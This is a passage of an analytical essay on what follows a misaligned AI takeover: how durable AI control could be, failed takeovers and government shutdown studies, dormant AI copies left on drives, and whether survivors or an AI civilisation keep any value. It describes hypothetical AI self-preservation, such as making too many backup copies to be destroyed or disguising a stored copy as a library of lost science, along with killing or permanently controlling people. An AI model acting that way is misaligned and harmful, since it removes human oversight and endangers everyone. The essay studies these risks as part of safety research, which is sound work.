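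| Number of copies | Wrong bits after yearly correction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million a year |
| 3 | 3 a year |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 7 | 1 in about 29 billion years |

A few extra copies make an enormous difference, as long as their errors are independent. To keep them independent, the AI would have to store the copies far apart, so that a flood could not destroy most of them at once, and check them with equipment that did not share a fault. With those precautions, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that only a worldwide catastrophe or the deliberate action of intelligent agents could interrupt such an institution.

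Preserving an AI's data is easier than preserving its behaviour. In the discussion under *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, someone suggested that an AI could design a successor with enough error-correcting code to stay uncorrupted almost until the end of the universe. The reply was that this attributed "a magical quality to error correction code" across the different levels at which a system operates. Such code can restore a flipped bit, but it cannot determine whether a new plan still serves an old goal, or whether a factory built to the right blueprint is having an unexpected effect.

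This matters most if the AI keeps learning. In present-day AI systems, training shapes knowledge and goals together in the same set of numbers, so learning more could also change the AI's goals. It could avoid this if its goals were stored separately. A misaligned AI might therefore struggle to build a more capable successor that shared its goals, which is the problem its human makers had failed to solve.

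An institution could avoid this by regularly replacing its agents with fresh copies of the original, or by having older copies test newer ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an extreme version, in which the institution forbids any reasoning that might change its values, even if that ends progress in philosophy. One commenter doubted that only philosophy would suffer, because developing new technology often means answering philosophical questions about how to use it safely. This is a fair objection for an AI that wants to settle the galaxy without ever changing its values. It matters less for an AI that only has to destroy an occasional chip plant for a few thousand years, since it could do that with the technology it already had.

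### How control could end

Drift in the AI's goals would help survivors only if the AI started to value their freedom or lost interest in the Earth altogether. It might instead come to care about different machines, or a different kind of mathematics, and it would still have the same reason to stop a rival from appearing.

Some goals might lead an AI to shut itself down or fail. An AI that wanted to complete a particular project might finish it and switch itself off, although one that wanted to be certain the project was finished might go on checking forever. An AI that cared only about the number in its reward counter might set it to the maximum and neglect its power stations, but an AI that valued its counter would also have every reason to guard it against humans. Recovery by this route therefore depends on the AI having fairly particular goals, which would also have to let it take over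 the world before they caused it to fail.

Conflict between AIs is a more likely way for one to lose control. Copies in distant places might learn different things and begin to disagree, or several AIs that took over together might later fall out. A war between them could destroy the factories they all relied on. More often, perhaps, one side would win and take over what remained, and people would still be under AI control. Suppose the AI in charge has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing control in any year, but another AI replaces it nine times out of ten. The chance that the world becomes free of AI control is then about one in 10,000 a year. For ten hidden refuges, each with a 1% annual chance of being lost, these replacements would cut the chance that at least one refuge outlasts AI control from 25% to 3%.

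An outside shock could also disable the AI. One online commenter thought that humanity was resilient and that IT infrastructure was especially brittle because it depends on electricity and communications. A very strong solar storm, for example, could knock out power grids across much of the world while doing people little direct harm. But human companies build grids to be cheap, and an AI that expected to last for millennia could bury spare transformers. An asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption would do less harm to machines than to farming.

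Nobody has a reliable way to combine these dangers into an estimate of how long an AI would last. When the yearly risk of failure is uncertain, using the average risk can make the estimate far too low. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is fragile, with a 1% risk of failing each year, or sturdy, with a risk of one in a million. The average risk at the start is about 0.5% a year, and at that constant rate an AI would have essentially no chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the sturdy AI has a 99% chance of lasting that long, so the overall chance is about 50%. After 500 years of unbroken control, survivors should be more than 99% sure that the AI was the sturdy kind.

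Sceptics can point to many ways for an AI to fail, but to dismiss long-lasting control they would need to show that nearly every AI capable of taking over is fragile. That is hard to show, because an AI that could not maintain its hardware or manage its own copies would be less likely to take over in the first place.

### If the takeover fails

A takeover can fail because people stop it, or because the AI destroys something it needs. The damage could range from a few weeks of internet disruption to a war that kills most people. Afterwards, the survivors' chances of recovery would be much like those after any other disaster of that size, except that they might have to deal with abandoned weapons and would have good reason to distrust their computers. They would also face MacAskill's Sisyphus risk once they had rebuilt modern industry.

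Governments are not well prepared to stop an escaped AI. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that American officials could not lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. They might not know where it was running, its data centre might have backup power, and it is unclear who has the authority to act. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on on-site power. Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify. If the company running it refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. In an emergency, officials might ignore the law, but they would still have to find out where the AI was running.

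*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In four runs, participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They stressed the need for capabilities and resilience that a government would have to build before the crisis.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens people everywhere. It concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable or effective solution. It also concludes that governments should above all prevent such a situation, and that they need to plan and coordinate beforehand because hurried action by one country would be risky and probably insufficient. The analysis was preliminary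 and covered only a few options, so it doesn't prove that nothing would work. But it assumed a working government with all its resources, and people who had already lost control of the world would have far fewer.

People might not need to attack the AI if it still depended on them. Workers could refuse to maintain it, and survivors out of its reach could wait for its chips to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a catastrophe and recovering from it, so a violent attempt to defeat the AI could use up what people needed to rebuild.

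### If the AI wins and then breaks down

If the AI defeated humanity and stopped working within a few months, the world might look much as it would after a very severe war. Many engineers would still be alive, and stores of fuel and seed would remain. If the AI stopped after 300 years instead, people would have few of the old skills and hardly any usable machines. Humanity could still recover, as it might after any long collapse, unless the AI had already killed everyone or made the planet uninhabitable.

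In the invented example at the start of the argument, a takeover had a 2% chance of happening and left a 5% chance of recovery, so it added 1.9 percentage points to the risk of permanent loss. If the AI instead had an even chance of breaking down while people could still rebuild, and they then succeeded 80% of the time, the chance of recovery would rise to at least 40%. The takeover would then add no more than 1.2 points, which is much less than 1.9 but could still be more than twice the 0.5 points added by the war.

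### Copies left on old computers

Even after every machine running the AI had stopped, copies of it might remain on storage drives. A stored copy does nothing until someone loads it onto a working computer, but survivors could do that while rebuilding. They would have a strong reason to repair old data centres instead of reinventing computers, and they might not know what was on the drives.

The danger would probably shrink quickly. Solid-state drives may start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard disks keep data longer, but after decades of disuse their moving parts may no longer turn. Suppose the AI left complete copies of itself on 10,000 drives, and half of the readable ones failed every five years. About ten would be readable after 50 years, and after 100 years there would be only about a 1% chance that any were. Survivors would also need the right chips and software to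 run a copy, which would also be decaying. A society that took a thousand years to rebuild would be fairly safe from old drives, but one that recovered in 20 years by salvaging everything it could would be in much more danger.

An AI that foresaw its own breakdown could etch a copy of itself into glass or metal, or leave a copy on a small solar-powered computer that refreshes its own memory and repairs the files. Like the makers of human archives, the AI would then depend on someone finding the copy and being able to use it. It could improve its chances by presenting itself as a library of lost science. People who knew how the old world had ended might refuse to run anything they had not written themselves, but their descendants several centuries later might no longer believe the story.

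If someone did restart the copy, it would not automatically regain control. It would start on a few machines, in a society with much less to seize than the one it first attacked, and it would again need human labour. The survivors could have fully recovered by then and still face a second takeover attempt.

### If control lasts

How long the AI has to last depends on what it does to people. If it kills everyone within a decade, humanity cannot recover even if the AI breaks down the following year. If it leaves survivors in villages and only destroys any chip plants they build, it has to keep doing so for as long as there are survivors. If it failed after 50,000 years, their descendants could start to rebuild, and in Parfit's terms humanity would have lost very little of its future to the delay.

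Containment therefore requires a far more durable AI than extermination does. The more pessimistic estimate is that complex life can survive for 600 million years. To have an even chance of holding people back for that long, an AI would need a risk of failure of no more than about one in a billion per year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think institutions this stable are technically possible, but nobody has built anything close. An AI that doubted it would last that long would have a reason to kill the villagers while it still could, unless it valued keeping them alive.

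## Would an AI civilisation, or humans living under one, make the loss less than total?

Even if the AI lasts and nobody ever rebuilds, some people might live under its control, perhaps comfortably. If it killed everyone, it might build a civilisation of its own. Either outcome could preserve part of what makes the future valuable.

### Why an AI might keep people alive

An AI that had taken over might spare people because it cared about them slightly, because someone had rewarded it for doing so, or because sparing them would take few of its resources. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and perhaps a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because several AIs were racing one another. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists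 and is enough. Greenblatt thinks keeping the Earth intact would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and running people as computer copies perhaps a trillionth.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano compares an AI sparing a tiny share of its resources for humans with what people already do. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on the environment, on strangers they mostly don't care about, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Soares had argued in the original post that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as giving it entirely the right goals. In his reply to Christiano, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but thought it might replace them with a version it liked better, just as people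 who set out to preserve nature might remove the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their taste. Soares would not count humans remade in that way as survivors.

A slight concern for people may also be too small to save them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each human death and gains 1,000 units from using a star. Eight billion people are then worth eight million stars to it, so it would leave the solar system alone if that were all it had to give up. But if sparing people delayed its spread, the expansion of the universe would put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach. If the AI lost one galaxy of 100 billion stars this way, it would lose about 12,500 times what it gained by sparing people. One galaxy may be only a billionth of everything it could reach, but that is reassuring only if extra galaxies matter less to an AI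 that already has many. The reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%.

Bargaining would be easiest before a takeover, while people still had something to offer. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects misaligned AIs to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade within existing institutions, since no single AI is likely to be strong enough to overthrow them. Greenblatt would not call that a takeover if the AIs mostly kept their side of the deals. Carlsmith considers a less friendly version, in which people have to share power with an AI that has made too many backup copies of itself for them to destroy. Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to take more power.

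After a takeover, the offer might have to come from someone else, such as aliens whom the AI could meet as it spreads through space and who would reward it for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt also mentions acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act on the prediction. The reader who doubted slight caring gave trade with aliens most of the remaining hope, at 5 to 10%, but thought the aliens' kindness would have to be oddly specific. They would have to mind the loss of humans in particular and not accept a trillion other happy beings instead. Turchin tries persuasion in *Message to Any Future AI*, which he wrote for an unfriendly AI to read early in its development.

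Nobody has tested any of these motives in an AI that had nothing to fear from people, so the estimates are mostly guesses about its psychology. They are still reason to treat human survival as a serious possibility, though its value would depend on the kind of life the AI allowed.

### Comfort without self-government

If people lived well under an AI's permanent control, humanity would not have recovered, but whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on how much of the future's value was lost.

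Greaves offers a way to measure this, using extinction as the benchmark. Let *B* be the expected value of the future before the takeover, *T* its expected value given the takeover, and *X* its expected value if humanity had immediately but painlessly died out. In a slightly simplified form, the takeover is an existential catastrophe if

(*B* − *T*) / (*B* − *X*) > *α*,

where *α* is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

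If *B* is 100, *X* is zero and comfortable lives under the AI would be worth 20, the loss is 80%, which counts as an existential catastrophe if *α* is 50% but not if it is 90%. A small chance of escape hardly changes this. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. If people had the same chance of escaping the AI, and escape restored the full value of the future, *T* would rise from 20 to 20.8 and the loss would be 79.2%. A definition based on the best future still possible would miss this loss, because people could still escape and reach that future. Greaves would call a successful escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

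People might not know that they had lost control. In another of Greaves's examples, a resistance movement reasonably hopes to overthrow a dictatorship that advanced AI has secretly made permanent. Greaves thinks it more natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the regime took over than when people discovered the truth. An AI might similarly let people hold elections and run their own towns for centuries, and they might discover its control only when they tried to build something it would not allow.

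How much value a comfortable life under the AI would preserve depends heavily on whether people would otherwise have settled other worlds. If eight billion people at a time lived for 80 years each, the Earth would support about 10¹⁷ lives over Parfit's billion years. For a utilitarian who expected people to stay on the Earth anyway, an AI that looked after them well might preserve nearly everything. But *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) cites Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread through space could support far more than 10²³ lives. A billion good years on Earth would provide less than a millionth of that, so nearly all the potential value would be lost unless the AI's own civilisation was worth something.

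Some people deny that losing control would be bad in itself. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs would make most of the important decisions in the best future, because they could be kinder, cleverer and faster than people. The essay compares this to voters handing power to their representatives. It also suggests a compromise in which people keep the resources near Earth and AIs use distant space to create as much value as possible.

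An AI that conquered the galaxy and spared the Earth would divide space in much the same way, but its takeover is hard to defend on these grounds. Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, that they can do moral philosophy well and will change their values for good reasons, and that they have managed smaller things, such as companies. A misaligned AI that seized power would fail at least the first test. Voters can also remove their representatives, while people might have no way to remove such an AI. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AIs may eventually be right for humanity, but wants people to choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them. Someone who agrees would see even a takeover by a kind and competent AI as a serious loss.

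### Barnett's catastrophe of replacement

If the AI killed everyone, its survival might still be better than an empty planet. Barnett argues that Bostrom's case for prioritising extinction prevention over almost everything else works for a giant asteroid, which could end any prospect of a civilisation spreading from Earth. He argues that it works much less well for AI, because the AIs that destroyed humanity would presumably carry on, build a civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxy. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a terrible disaster for the eight billion people who died, but it would not destroy the 10²³ future lives in Bostrom's calculation, because AIs would live in place of humans.

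In an earlier essay, *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett compares this to one human generation replacing another. In both cases, those who ran the world disappear and others who did not exist before take over. Barnett suspects that people who regard only the AI case as an astronomical loss are being speciesist, meaning that they favour humans simply because of their species. But the comparison omits that parents usually bring up their successors and pass on much of what they care about, whereas a misaligned AI would kill its predecessors and pursue goals they would reject.

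The argument greatly affects how long a delay in AI development would be worthwhile. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by one point would save 80 million lives on average. Barnett estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die during the ten years. If extinction also prevented 10²³ future lives, the same cut would save 10²¹ lives on average, and the ten-year delay would be an easy choice. Barnett also doubts that a delay would lower the risk much.

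Barnett's conclusion depends on the AI's survival at least as much as the argument that recovery is impossible does. If an AI killed everyone and then broke down for lack of spare parts, it would leave no civilisation behind. The result would be much like that of an asteroid impact, except that some other species might eventually evolve to take humanity's place. Barnett's argument also requires the AI civilisation to be worth having.

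### Would the successors' lives be worth anything?

AISafety.info expects a misaligned AI's civilisation to contain little that people value. The AI would build large, complicated projects, but joy and consciousness would probably not help with them. The article does not assume that people's present values are correct, since people may change their minds after reflection, but it says an AI would not reflect in this way just because it was good at achieving its goals.

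In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suggests that consciousness may arise fairly easily. Many people believe both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If they are right, consciousness would have evolved at least twice, in very different nervous systems. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and computers could process information in the same way. An AI could also enjoy achieving a pointless goal, since wanting a paperclip seems to Barnett no sillier than wanting a luxury watch.

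The octopus is reasonable evidence that consciousness does not need a human brain, but weaker evidence that a computer could be conscious, because octopuses and humans are both animals that use nerve cells to protect their bodies. Barnett replies that AIs trained to cope with the physical world might face similar pressures.

Barnett also doubts that humans would use the universe much better than AIs would. Few people are total utilitarians, and humans seem to create conscious beings mostly to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. On this view, the number of conscious machines under either humans or AIs would depend mainly on whether such machines worked more efficiently than unconscious ones. A commenter disagreed, expecting most future minds to exist because somebody wanted them to rather than because the economy needed them. If so, it matters a great deal what the rulers of the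 future want, even if only a few of them want to create happy lives.

In a 2018 essay on the subject, later analysed in *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, Christiano distinguishes whether an AI deserves kindness, as it would if it could suffer, from whether people should be glad for it to get what it wants. The two are easy to confuse, but an AI could deserve kindness and still want to fill the universe with something worthless. Optimists tend to think of AIs as humanity's children, but Christiano finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some equivalent of profit. He also worries that companies will be able to make AIs that are extremely good at seeming to deserve sympathy, whether or not they do.

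Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI, one that tries to do what people want. If extinction is worth nothing, a future under a good successor must be worth at least 90% of the future with an aligned AI. He thinks some misaligned AIs would be good successors. His example is a civilisation that evolved in a computer simulation under Earth-like conditions and turned out to be kind to others. Nobody is likely to build an AI that way, but if an AI like that would be a good successor, AIs built in more ordinary ways might be too.

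He guessed, with great uncertainty, that the value of misaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might make up for 25% of what people would lose by building them. He added that more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%. At 25%, the loss on Greaves's measure would be about 75%, which again counts as an existential catastrophe on only one of the two thresholds.

Carlsmith does not expect all sufficiently intelligent minds to come to want the same good things just because those things are right. An AI built to lose at chess, for example, would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. Carlsmith finds it harder to judge whether intelligent agents might converge for other reasons, such as the benefits of cooperation, but notes that a much more powerful AI would have little need to cooperate with humans.

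Barnett's best reason for optimism is probably that AIs learn from a huge amount of human writing. They are likely to pick up human ideas about what is valuable, so a misaligned AI might want something close to what people want rather than something as strange as paperclips. But this is less comforting if the AI has killed everyone. Suppose half of the AIs that might take over have fairly humane values and half have very alien ones, and that 10% of the humane ones and 60% of the alien ones would kill everybody. Only one in seven of the AIs that did so would be humane. These figures are invented, but any AI with humane values should be less likely than others to exterminate people for a small gain. So the AIs most likely to leave no humans are also the least likely to be good replacements for them. This inference is weaker if an AI killed people in a desperate fight to survive, since even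 decent people have done terrible things in wars.

The loss could also be more than total. Pain evolved in animals because it helps to guide behaviour. An AI indifferent to suffering might build huge numbers of workers that felt pain, if that was the most efficient way to control them. *T* would then be below zero, and the loss on Greaves's measure would exceed 100%.

### Opposite conclusions from the same fact

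Whether the AI's survival makes a takeover better or worse depends on what one values. People will judge three possible outcomes quite differently according to whether they care mainly about the people now alive, about humans governing themselves, or about flourishing minds of any kind.

| What one values most | Everyone dies and the AI soon fails | Everyone dies and the AI builds a lasting civilisation | The AI keeps people comfortable and under control for good |
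|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive | Total loss | Total loss | Small loss, or a gain if the AI cures diseases |
| Human self-rule | Total loss | Total loss | Nearly total loss |
| Flourishing minds of any kind | Large loss, unless another species takes over | Anything from a gain to worse than extinction | Depends mostly on what the AI does elsewhere |

Once everyone is dead, the AI's survival matters only to someone who values minds of any kind. That person might hope the AI lasts for billions of years if its civilisation is happy and breaks down quickly if it isn't.

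If some people are still alive, the AI's survival matters a great deal to anyone who values self-rule, because its breakdown would give the survivors' descendants a chance to rebuild. For the survivors, how the AI treats them matters more than whether it lasts another million years. If they depend on it for food or medicine, they might even be worse off if it failed.

Barnett and AISafety.info therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same fact, and neither makes a mistake in logic. They disagree partly about whether AIs would be conscious, which evidence might one day help to settle, and partly about whether human values have any special claim on the future. A commenter on *The standard case for delaying AI* argued that the universe would be worse "by our lights" because AIs would not share whatever makes people care about things. Barnett answered that people do not all share one set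 of values either, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the objection sounds. That is a good reply to someone who claims to be impartial, but it does not refute someone who openly cares more about humanity, just as most people care more about their own families.

### Effects beyond Earth

An AI that spread into space could also affect civilisations that have nothing to do with humans. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so machines travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every part of it within about a million years. If another intelligent species were equally likely to appear at any time in the next billion years, there would be a 99.9% chance that the machines would reach its planet first. They might take the planet apart before the species could evolve.

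A nuclear war that killed every human would not harm alien life elsewhere. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one participant concluded that if valuable alien life could arise within reach of the Earth, an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than humanity destroying itself with nuclear weapons.

Greaves's measure can include the loss of aliens displaced by an AI from Earth. Happy aliens elsewhere do not make human extinction any less of a loss, and their value cancels out of the calculation unless something from Earth affects them, as such an AI would. Suppose the aliens' future is worth 30 on a scale where humanity's is worth 100, and an AI civilisation worth nothing destroys both. The loss is then 130% of the loss from human extinction alone. An AI civilisation worth 130 or more would make up for both, at least for someone who thinks that happy minds can replace one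 another.

A misaligned AI that spread through space might find no alien civilisations to harm. If the odds of intelligent life arising on a habitable planet are below one in 10²⁴, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought quite possible, the AI might spread for billions of years without displacing anyone. Any alien civilisations that do exist might have powerful AIs able to defend them. A human civilisation that spread through space could displace aliens too, so how much worse the AI would be for them depends on whether humans would have left them room.
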